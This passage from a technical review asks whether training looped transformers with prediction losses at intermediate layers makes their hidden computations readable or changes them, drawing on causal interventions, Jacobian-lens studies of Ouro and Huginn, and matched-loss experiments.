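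The looped models that Liang and colleagues studied also had to track which relation to apply next, which a readout of the current entity does not show. A relation token's hidden state changes after the model uses the relation, and the models depended on this signal. When the researchers replaced the next relation's state with the one it would normally have two loops later, the model usually skipped that relation, and the share of correct steps fell from 100% to 9.4%. Adding the average difference between the two kinds of state restored the share to 100%, while adding a random vector of the same length had no effect.

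### Readable values that the model does not use

In the same study, one value stays readable after it has stopped being useful. In the second design, each entity on the path appears at the position of the relation that leads to it. Liang and colleagues copied the hidden state for the second entity to a later position and measured how strongly the model then predicted the entity that the next relation would lead to.

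| Copied state | Highest average probability of the resulting entity |
|---|---|
| When the entity first became readable | 0.650 |
| Five loops later | 0.038 |
| Five loops later, with a "freshness" direction added | 0.698 |
| When first readable, with the same direction subtracted | 0.031 |

The output head still decoded 96.9% of the older states to the correct entity, but the model could hardly use those states for the next step. Two states can therefore decode to the same word even when only one of them is useful to the later computation. Old and new states also differ in length and in other ways, so the direction may not be a single switch that the model controls.

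In the latent chain-of-thought model, the head decoded the intermediate result of a two-step problem at all six latent steps, with an average probability between 0.36 and 0.71. To test which positions mattered, Liang and Pan changed the second number in the problem, which spoiled the intermediate result, and then restored the original hidden state at one position at a time. Restoring the marker that opens the latent steps recovered all of the lost accuracy. Restoring the first latent step recovered about 80% of it, and restoring the second in the earlier layers recovered about 70%. Restoring the later steps recovered none.

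The third and fourth steps can carry the result to the answer, although the previous finding alone would suggest that the last four steps held unused copies. When the researchers blocked the answer position's access to all but one position in the latent section, any one of the first four steps was enough to recover most of the accuracy. Restoring only the third or fourth step may fail because the other positions still hold the wrong value. The fifth and sixth steps failed both tests, which makes them the best evidence of readable values that the answer does not depend on.

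Researchers have found the same gap in other networks. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined vision transformers that count objects. In the last layer, probes could recover the count from the states at image positions containing the objects, but replacing those states had no effect on the answer. In middle layers, replacing the states at such positions changed the answer, even though probes recovered little about the count from them. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) tested whether models represent which broader concept a word belongs to. Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B scored fairly well on both decoding and causal influence, whereas Qwen3 14B often scored reasonably on decoding but poorly on influence. The size of the gap depends on the model, so a result from one may not hold for another.

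These studies did not use deep supervision, so they don't measure how often it produces unused values. There is reason to expect some, because deep supervision lets a value in an early layer lower the loss at that layer, whether or not a later layer uses it. In ordinary training, the value has to help later layers to lower the loss. An unused value can still affect the output, since the residual stream carries it upwards unless a later layer cancels it. But a prediction can do this without contributing to the steps that produce the final answer.

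### Training layers on intermediate targets

The main reply to the first argument is that an early layer's target doesn't have to be the next token. If researchers know which intermediate value a layer should represent, they can train the head to decode that value instead. *Enhancing Non-English Capabilities of English-Centric Large Language Models* (Huo, Feng and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea, under the name deep supervision fine-tuning, to models trained mostly on English text.

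Earlier studies had suggested that such models handle a question in another language in three stages: the lower layers convert it into something close to English, the middle layers work on it in that form, and the upper layers convert the result back. Huo and colleagues, who presented their method at the AAAI conference in 2025, gave the first two stages their own targets. For a question in Chinese, the total loss is

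total loss = CE_L(Chinese answer) + CEᵢ(English question) + CEⱼ(English answer).

Layer i is a lower layer, layer j a middle one and layer L the last. The model's own output head decodes all three. The loss on the English question updates only the layers, not the head. In a milder version, the two extra losses reward a high cosine similarity between the model's hidden states for the Chinese question and its English equivalent, without using the head.

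To choose the layers, the researchers looked for where the readout's uncertainty dropped. In Llama 2 7B, it dropped at layer 2 and again from about layer 15. They then tried the English-answer target at every fifth layer from 5 to 30, and layer 15 gave the best results.

The method usually improved answers to questions in Chinese, Vietnamese and Arabic. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning on translated instructions, the version that uses the head raised Llama 2 7B's score on one set of Arabic reading questions from 21.62 to 28.26. On a set of general-knowledge questions in Chinese, the score rose only from 40.70 to 40.87. The method hurt translation much more. The table gives Llama 2's scores on COMET, an automatic measure of translation quality, with each extra loss added separately.

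| Extra loss | English to Chinese | Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.37 | 63.12 |
| Head decodes the English question | 36.79 | 64.10 |
| Head decodes the English answer | 46.50 | 63.68 |
| Similarity, lower layer | 75.62 | 82.58 |
| Similarity, middle layer | 74.49 | 83.98 |

Training the head to decode English from the earlier layers made the layers most directly readable, but it badly damaged translation into Chinese. Making the hidden states more similar across languages improved translation in both directions.

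The targets also only partly answer the sceptic's objection, because an English answer at layer 15 is still a prediction of the final answer, in a different language. If someone asked in Chinese for the capital of the country where Mount Fuji is, the middle layer's target would be "Tokyo". Training would not reward the layer for producing "Japan", the intermediate step.

Fan and colleagues trained LOTUS, a looped model, on worked solutions to maths problems, using the actual steps as targets. In the 3-billion-parameter version, the output head's top choice matched the reference solution for 70.9% of the tokens. When they trained the same model only on the final answers, the match fell to 9.4%. Training on intermediate targets can therefore make steps readable when training only on the answer does not.

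### The model's own method or an imposed one

If a layer has been trained to produce a particular word, finding that word in its readout shows that the training worked, but not that the model would have computed the word without that training or that it uses the word.

Some evidence suggests that Huo and colleagues reinforced a method the model already used. The earlier studies had decoded English from the middle layers of ordinary models, and layer 15, where the English-answer target worked best, is also where the readout's uncertainty begins its second drop. But if the extra losses had only made an existing process visible, they should not have cut the English-to-Chinese score by almost half. Huo and colleagues attribute that drop to the strict requirement that internal layers convert the text into English. Their other evidence is test scores and a plot in which Chinese and English sentences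 lie closer together after training. They did not run the test that the third argument requires, which is to change the English content of a middle layer and see whether the Chinese answer changes with it.

The comparison in LOTUS is more revealing because it includes a model that was trained only on final answers and found its own method. That model solved 63.3% of the GSM8K problems, compared with 70.0% for the model that also learned the steps. It either represented the steps in a form that the output head could not decode or reached its answers in some other way. In both cases, the readable solution in LOTUS does not describe what the model trained only on answers was doing.

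The imposed steps may still be part of how LOTUS works. When Fan and colleagues removed the loss on the answer and kept the loss on the steps, the match with the reference solutions fell to 9.1%, so the steps became readable only when the model also had to use the same hidden states to answer. The readouts also included steps from other valid solutions. Of the numbers that appeared only in such a solution, 64.0% were among the head's top five choices at some position. But showing that the answer depends on a particular step would require intervening on that step alone.

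CODI shows that training on written steps can make intermediate results readable even without a target for each latent step. Its late intermediate results stayed readable when Liang and Pan removed only the requirement to match the teacher's hidden states. Those results disappeared when the researchers also stopped training the network to write out the steps.

Models that find their own steps may not follow the schedule a researcher would choose. In *Inside the Loop*, the eight-loop model took about two loops to make its first hop and later made two hops in a single loop. A model with four loops learned to make several hops per loop, which let it answer eight-hop questions. Training that model to show one new node per loop would have ruled this out, because four loops would have covered only four hops.

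Whether it matters that the training imposes a method on the model depends on why someone wants to read the layers. A developer who wants a new model to reason in steps that people can follow can accept an imposed method as long as the model actually uses it. The developer could check this by replacing one decoded step with another, such as a 7 with an 8 in the middle of a calculation, and seeing whether the answer changes to match. But if a researcher wants to know how an existing model reaches its answers, the same training would replace the method under study with one the researcher chose.

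## Whether supervision changes the computation being read

Deep supervision could make a model readable in two different ways. It might leave the computation unchanged and only move each layer's results into directions that the output head decodes, as when the first state in the two-layer example changes from (0, 1) to (1, 0). Researchers could then also use the readouts to learn how an ordinary model works. Or it might change what the layers compute, and then the readouts would describe a different model. The most detailed evidence comes from looped transformers, because one large model, Ouro, was trained with a prediction loss after every loop, and another, Huginn, was trained with a loss only at its output.

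### Three models under the same lens

Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, compared these two models with an ordinary transformer.

| | Ouro-2.6B | Huginn | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 2.6 billion | 3.5 billion | 27 billion |
| Structure | 48 layers, run 4 times | 2 layers, then 4 layers run 16 times, then 2 more | 64 layers, run once |
| Layers applied in total | 192 | 68 | 64 |
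| Prediction loss | After every loop | At the output only | At the output only |

Wang and Reid used the Jacobian lens, which translates a hidden state through the average derivative of the layers above it. The lens needs one map per layer, but each of Ouro's 48 layers runs four times, on a different state each time. Wang and Reid treated each run as a separate virtual layer. With loops and layers numbered from zero, layer 5 in the third loop (loop 2) becomes virtual layer 2 × 48 + 5 = 101. The model is then a stack of 192 layers with shared weights, and the usual derivative calculation applies exactly.

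For all three models, Wang and Reid averaged the derivatives over the same 1,000 Wikipedia passages. They first ended every map at the last virtual layer, which failed on both looped models. In Ouro, these maps showed only punctuation throughout the first three loops, although maps ending at each loop's own last layer showed meaningful concepts from the second loop onwards. In Huginn, a map worked only within about two passes of its endpoint. They therefore made several maps for each model, ending at all four loop ends in Ouro and, eventually, after every pass in Huginn.

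### Readable where the loss applies

Ouro's output head can decode the state without a map at the end of each loop, where training applied the head directly. After the first three loops, the KL divergence between the head's readout and the final distribution was 1.7, 0.5 and 0.1 nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). The top token after the third loop matched the final one 92% of the time. The head did less well one layer before the end of the fourth loop, even though that state is 47 layers deeper than the end of the third. The divergence there was 0.8 nats, and the top token matched 71% of the time.

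Wang and Reid also checked how often the head's top token matched the token the model wrote next. In Ouro, the two matched 64–71% of the time at the loop ends but only 1–7% in the middle of a loop. In Qwen, the match rate never exceeded 9% between layers 8 and 40. So even with the losses, the inside of Ouro's loops was about as hard to decode as the middle of an ordinary model. Huginn's match rate was 15–25% at nearly every depth of its loop and 63% at its output.

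Wang and Reid attribute Ouro's pattern to deep supervision, but sharing weights could produce some of it. Every loop ends with the same layer, which has to write a state for the output head in the fourth loop. That layer might write in the head's directions after every loop even if the earlier loops had no losses. *Hyperloop Transformers* (2026) found that two kinds of looped model were most closely aligned with the vocabulary at the end of each loop, and attributed this to looping. The drop one layer before the end is not distinctive either, since Shibata and colleagues found that ordinary transformers often sharply change the hidden state's direction in their last layer.

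Wang and Reid suggest that Huginn's weak but steady readability comes from a kind of implicit deep supervision, because its training varied the number of passes through the loop. However, the loop's states always went through two more layers, called the coda, before reaching the head.

### A concept on both sides of a loop boundary

To test whether content survives from one loop to the next, Wang and Reid used the prompt "Fact: The currency used in the country shaped like a boot is". The model has to identify Italy, which the prompt does not name. In the first loop, the lens showed only footwear words such as "boots" and "shoe". In the second loop it showed "Italy", which remained readable in the third and fourth.

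They then took a state from the middle of the second loop and applied to it the average derivative of the layers between that point and the middle of the third loop. If those layers carried "Italy" forward in a consistent way, the concept should have been recoverable from the result.

| Map | Layers crossed | "Italy" recoverable afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, from the middle layers to a later endpoint | 39 | Yes |
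| Ouro, from the middle of a loop to its end | 11–23 | Yes |
| Ouro, from the middle of loop 2 to the middle of loop 3 | 32–60 | No |

Separate checks confirmed that the states at both ends of every map contained the concept, but across Ouro's loop boundary, the mapped state had only about a tenth as much of the "Italy" direction as the real state in the third loop. Its overall size shrank much less, to between 27% and 46%. Distance alone does not seem to explain the failure, since Qwen's map kept the concept across 39 layers.

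Wang and Reid's explanation is that the loss forces each loop to end in a state that resembles a prediction. Each loop decodes its results into directions that stand for tokens, and the next loop encodes them again in its own form. This re-encoding is nonlinear, so one average linear map cannot capture it. As further evidence, they split long maps in two at a loop end and multiplied the two averages. In Ouro, the product almost equalled the average map for the whole distance, with a cosine similarity of 0.94 to 1.00, which suggests that the state at a loop end is a self-contained summary of what came before. Similar splits gave 0.69 to 0.95 in Qwen and 0.25 to 0.84 in Huginn.

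Huginn is trained without a loss at the boundaries between its passes. When the prompt asked for the capital of the country famous for sushi, "Tokyo" became readable by the second or third pass and stayed readable through all sixteen. Wang and Reid conclude that the supervised ends of Ouro's loops, rather than looping in general, destroy such content.

The Huginn and Ouro results aren't directly comparable because they come from maps of different lengths. "Tokyo" was readable in every part of Huginn through a map with a nearby endpoint, and "Italy" was also readable this way in Ouro from the second loop onwards. A single long map fails in Huginn too, after about two passes, or eight layers. Huginn's maps do carry concepts across one or two boundaries, but over a much shorter distance than in Ouro's test. The evidence from Ouro also follows only one concept in one prompt.

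A failed map also does not show how "Italy" got into the third loop. That loop may have re-encoded it from the summary at the end of the second loop, or recomputed it from the word "boot". Wang and Reid describe the first process when they discuss the boundary and the second when they discuss their interventions. Only the first would mean that the state the head can decode is a step in the computation.

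Another experiment makes the two models look more alike. Huginn receives an encoded copy of the prompt at every pass. When Wang and Reid cut off that copy halfway through, the answer's median rank went from 11 to 2,749 within one pass, and soon to about 40,000, which is chance level. When they instead replaced it with the copy from a different prompt, the output changed to the new prompt's answer in all 30 trials. So "Tokyo" lasts because Huginn keeps rebuilding it from the prompt, and neither model simply stores a finished result.

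### Changing what the models represent

Wang and Reid also used the lens's word directions to edit hidden states in all three models, repeating the experiments from Gurnee and colleagues' original study. Four of these experiments are the most relevant to supervision.

| Edit and measure of success | Qwen3.6-27B | Ouro-2.6B | Huginn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the concept the model is about to name; the new one enters the top five | 69% | 80% | 98% |
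| Inject a concept the model was not using; the model's top answer names it | None | 31% | None |
| Swap a concept used in reasoning; the answer changes to match | 42% | 38% | 13% |
| Swap the unstated step in a question that needs two facts; the answer changes to match | 52% | 29% | 6% |

Huginn's scores in the last two rows are low partly because, even without any edit, it answered only 44% and 28% of those questions correctly.

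In Ouro, the third experiment worked best when the researchers made the swap in every loop from the second to the fourth, which succeeded in 38% of trials. Making it only in the second loop lowered the success rate to 21%. In the failed trials, the edit took effect at first, and the new answer reached a median rank of 7 at the end of the second loop. By the end of the fourth, it had fallen to 44 and the original answer had returned to first place. Someone reading the second loop's output would have seen what the model represented at that point but wrongly predicted its final answer.

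Removing one concept's direction in the second loop changed none of 42 correct answers, but removing the ten directions that best described each state left only six of them correct. The later loops can therefore repair a small change but not a large one. Someone who edits only one direction could wrongly conclude that the second loop doesn't matter.

Wang and Reid's main conclusion about supervision, drawn from the first two rows, is that a model can redirect content it has computed itself without explicit supervision at every pass, but needs such supervision to put newly injected content into words. When Huginn was already about to name something, 124 of 126 swaps brought the new concept into the top five. But none of 97 injected concepts reached the top 100, although the strongest injections improved their median rank from 40,666 to 16,258. Only Ouro named injected concepts, and it did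 so equally often after further training for reasoning.

The evidence for the second part is weak. The two experiments differ in more than the source of the concept. The swap acts at every token position, including the one where the model answers, while the injection acts only on the user's instruction, so attention has to carry it to the answer. Huginn also receives the prompt again on every pass, which Wang and Reid say makes edits fade unless researchers keep renewing them. Their results table also lists injected concepts as reportable in the original study, which examined what they call a standard transformer. So explicit supervision at every pass cannot be necessary in general, even if it helped Ouro.

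*Loop as a Bridge* (2026) reports that Ouro became better at identifying an injected concept only when the injection came in the final loop. If a loss after each loop were enough to make that loop's contents reportable, injections in earlier loops should have helped too. Later loops may have overwritten them, as happened to the swaps in the second loop.

### Earlier attempts to read Huginn

In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) had already looked for intermediate steps in Huginn. They gave it problems such as (9 + 8) × 2 and told it to answer without writing out its working. They decoded the state after each of the four repeated layers both with the output head alone and with the coda followed by the output head.

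The two methods often gave different results for the same state. After the fourth layer, the head alone gave "inc", "unity" and "friendships", while the coda followed by the head gave "6", "5" and "1". After the first layer, the head alone mostly gave numbers, while the coda followed by the head gave general words such as "answer". In training, the coda receives only the state after the fourth layer, so it makes sense that it works best on that state.

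Wang and Reid, by contrast, found that decoding Huginn with the head alone worked best after the fourth layer of each pass. They averaged over all positions in eight chat prompts, while Lu and colleagues used only the last position of arithmetic questions. This difference may explain some of the conflict. Huginn's readability depends on the layer, the prompt and the decoding method, so a single figure for a model without deep supervision can be misleading.

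Lu and colleagues also tracked the intermediate result and the final answer (6 and 7 for 2 × 3 + 1) through the sixteen passes on 67 problems that Huginn solved. If the model worked step by step, the intermediate result should have become prominent first. Instead, both numbers rose quickly in the early passes, and the answer usually ranked higher. Their order reversed at around the sixth pass in most examples, which might mean that the model was revising its answer, but Lu and colleagues could not test this because they did not change any hidden states. On GSM8K, Huginn solved at most 4.93% of the problems without written working and 24.87% with it, so there may have been few hidden steps to find.

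Later work confirms that a looped model can give useful early predictions without a loss at every loop. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Looped Transformers Better for (Almost) Free*, used the prediction after the first loop to improve the last one. If z₁ and z_R are the scores after the first and last loops, the new scores are

z′ = z_R + ω(z_R − z₁),

where ω sets how far to move away from the early prediction. Average scores rose in all four families of looped model they tested. Ouro was the only one with a loss after every loop. Huginn and Parcae were two of the others, and the fourth family came from adding loops to a frozen ordinary model. In the models that have layers after the loop, the early state passed through those layers before the head read it. The method needs only a weaker prediction of the same token, so it doesn't show that these early states are equally easy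 to interpret.

### What else differs between the models

Ouro and Huginn differ in size, training data and architecture as well as in their losses. Ouro starts from the token embeddings, receives the prompt once and repeats its whole stack. Huginn starts from random noise, receives the prompt at every pass and repeats only four layers, which sit between two pairs of layers that are not repeated. Wang and Reid acknowledge that they cannot separate the effects of these differences with only one pretrained model of each kind.

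Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Looped Models Done Right*, tested the three architectural differences one at a time by turning an Ouro-style model into a Huginn-style one, training a new model from scratch at each step. Every model had 730 million parameters, was trained on 336 billion tokens of the same data and applied 112 layers in total.

| Model | MATH500 | GSM8K | BBH-CoT |
|---|---|---|---|
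| Whole stack repeated, as in Ouro | 20.8% | 55.0% | 45.8% |
| Only the middle layers repeated | 32.8% | 62.0% | 48.3% |
| Prompt supplied again at every pass | 29.2% | 59.5% | 54.9% |
| Random starting state, as in Huginn | 27.4% | 60.7% | 54.4% |

MATH500, like GSM8K, contains maths problems, and BBH-CoT contains varied reasoning tasks. Repeating only the middle layers improved the maths scores most. Supplying the prompt again helped with tasks that depend on details in the prompt but lowered maths scores, possibly because it keeps pulling the state back towards the input. Changing the starting state had mixed effects. Huang and colleagues did not repeat these comparisons with several random seeds, so the smaller differences may be noise.

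They did not vary which loops received a loss, and they judged these models only by test scores, so their results cannot show whether supervision caused the differences that Wang and Reid found. But the other design choices changed those scores by up to 12 percentage points, which makes it harder to assume that supervision was the cause.

Olszowiec and colleagues reached a similar view from eight existing models. They attribute many of the differences to whether the prompt enters once or at every pass, and note that comparisons between published models cannot isolate one cause. Rebuilding content in each loop may not depend on supervision either. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) found that each pass of a looped model tends to go through much the same stages as an ordinary model's full computation, and that the next pass repeats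 them. A model that does this would compute "Italy" again in every loop, regardless of the loss used to train it.

### Pairs that differ in their losses

Two studies have trained the same architecture with and without losses on intermediate layers. Both found that these losses changed other properties of the model besides how well the output head could decode its layers.

In *Dense Supervision Is Not Enough*, Sharma and Vu (2026) trained small language models with four loops on Wikipedia text. One version had a loss only after the last loop, and the other averaged the losses after all four, using one shared output head. Averaged over three random seeds, the extra losses raised the final perplexity from 5.40 to 6.04 with 44 million parameters and from 4.88 to 5.35 with 129 million.

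The extra losses also left the later loops contributing little. In the supervised models, stopping after the first loop raised perplexity by no more than 1%. This happens because the output head normalises the hidden state, so the loss at each loop does not directly limit the state's length, while each loop adds to it. By the last loop, the average length was about 39,000 in the smaller supervised model, compared with 5,700 in the version with one loss.

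An update of a given size turns a long vector less than a short one. If the state is (1, 0) and a loop adds (0, 1), its direction changes by 45 degrees. If the state is (100, 0), the same update turns it by only about 0.6 degrees. As the states grew, later loops therefore had less effect on the prediction. Sharma and Vu then added a penalty on length to both versions, which made the later loops useful again. With the penalty, the extra losses worsened the score by less than before, by 0.16 in the smaller model (from 5.28 to 5.44) and 0.10 in the larger one (from 4.81 to 4.91).

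A researcher who read the supervised model without the penalty would see nearly every answer settle in the first loop. That would describe the model accurately, but the researcher would learn little about how many loops the task needs or how the version with one loss uses them. The result may not apply to Ouro, which normalises its state between loops, a step Sharma and Vu removed from their models so that length could build up.

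*Shared Weights, Selected Computations* examines what the loops compute in more detail, using a much simpler task. Its five matched pairs of models, described earlier, follow eight links through a graph in eight loops. One model in each pair has a loss only on the final node, and the other is also trained to output the next node after every loop.

After training, the researchers froze the models and ran a ninth loop. The models with one loss stayed at the answer, while those with step-by-step losses moved one node further. The researchers then fitted small linear layers that changed the state entering the ninth loop, to see which moves each model could make.

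| Training | Stays at the answer | Moves one link | Moves two links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on the final node only | 100% | 66.5% | 50.5% |
| Loss after every loop | 100% | 100% | 13.2% |

The models with one loss did better at moving two links at once in all five pairs. The added losses had therefore produced a more regular computation that was easier to read but less able to make this move. The linear layers could not gather information from other positions, so the frozen loop had to compute the next node. The low score could still reflect the limits of this kind of edit, since the two-link move might have appeared with a different edit.

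The same study fine-tuned two copies of Ouro on a word puzzle. Each step removes the leftmost adjacent pair of opposites, so "hot near far cold" loses "near far" and then "hot cold". One copy learned to show one removal per loop. The other learned only to name a requested removal after the fourth loop, and it could usually do so by the third. With a fitted linear layer, the second copy correctly answered requests for the fifth to eighth removals 98.0% of the time, compared with 7.8% for the first. But the study trained only one copy each way, and the two saw different requests in training. Both also started from a model already trained with a loss after every loop.

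These results are the best evidence that intermediate losses can reshape a computation, but most of them come from losses that impose particular steps. Ordinary deep supervision would instead have trained the graph models to predict the final node after every loop. In *Inside the Loop*, either supervising the intermediate layers or lowering the learning rate let an ordinary stack learn a task it otherwise failed. Intermediate losses can therefore affect whether a model learns a computation, though they were not essential in this case.

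### An experiment that could settle it

A direct test would train pairs of language models that differ only in their losses. Both models in a pair would start from the same weights and see the same text in the same order. One would have a loss only at the last layer, and the other would be trained to predict the next token at every layer through the shared head. The test would need several pairs with different starting weights, because training runs vary a lot. In the graph experiment, the models with one loss ranged from about 29% to 66% on moves of two links.

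Decoding layers through the output head is not enough to show whether supervision changes the computation, because it should work better on the supervised model either way. Researchers would need to fit separate probes and Jacobian lenses to the models trained with and without supervision, then swap intermediate concepts at each depth.

| Measurement | If the losses only expose the computation | If the losses change it |
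|---|---|---|
| Output head at early layers | Reads the supervised model better | Reads the supervised model better |
| Probes fitted to each model | Find the same concepts at the same depths | Find concepts at different depths, or not at all |
| Swapping an intermediate concept | Has the same effect at the same depths | Works at different depths, or with different strength |
| Final answers | Differ no more than between two ordinary runs | Differ more than between two ordinary runs |

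In the Mount Fuji example, this would mean finding where each model represents "Japan", replacing it with "France", and checking whether the answer changes from "Tokyo" to "Paris". If the swap worked at layers 10 to 20 in both models, the losses would probably have changed only how the head decodes those layers. If the supervised model answered "Tokyo" without depending on "Japan" at any layer, the losses would have removed that step from the computation.

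Three further controls would make the result easier to interpret. The total gradient should be about the same size in both models, because otherwise the extra losses also act like a higher learning rate. The researchers should compare the models at equal final loss as well as equal training time, since a weaker model may compute its predictions differently just because it is weaker. They could also train a third model with a separate head for each layer. If it changed in the same way as the model with a shared head, the cause would be training early layers to make predictions, not sharing the head.

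The experiment would also need looped models to explain the results from Ouro and Huginn. There would be four versions, with and without a loss after every loop, and with and without the prompt supplied at each pass. If "Italy" failed to cross the loop boundary in both supervised versions but crossed it in the other two, supervision would be the likely cause. If the result depended on the prompt instead, the explanation based on decoding and encoding would be doubtful.

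An experiment of this size is realistic. Huang and colleagues have trained matched looped models that solve more than half of the problems in GSM8K, and training a second version of each with different losses would roughly double the number of runs. But as of early December 2026, no published study appears to have combined matched losses in a language model with swaps of intermediate concepts. Sharma and Vu matched the losses but did not test concepts, *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* did both but mainly on small graphs, and Wang and Reid tested concepts in models that were not matched. Wang and Reid call for training runs that vary only what happens at the boundary between loops.
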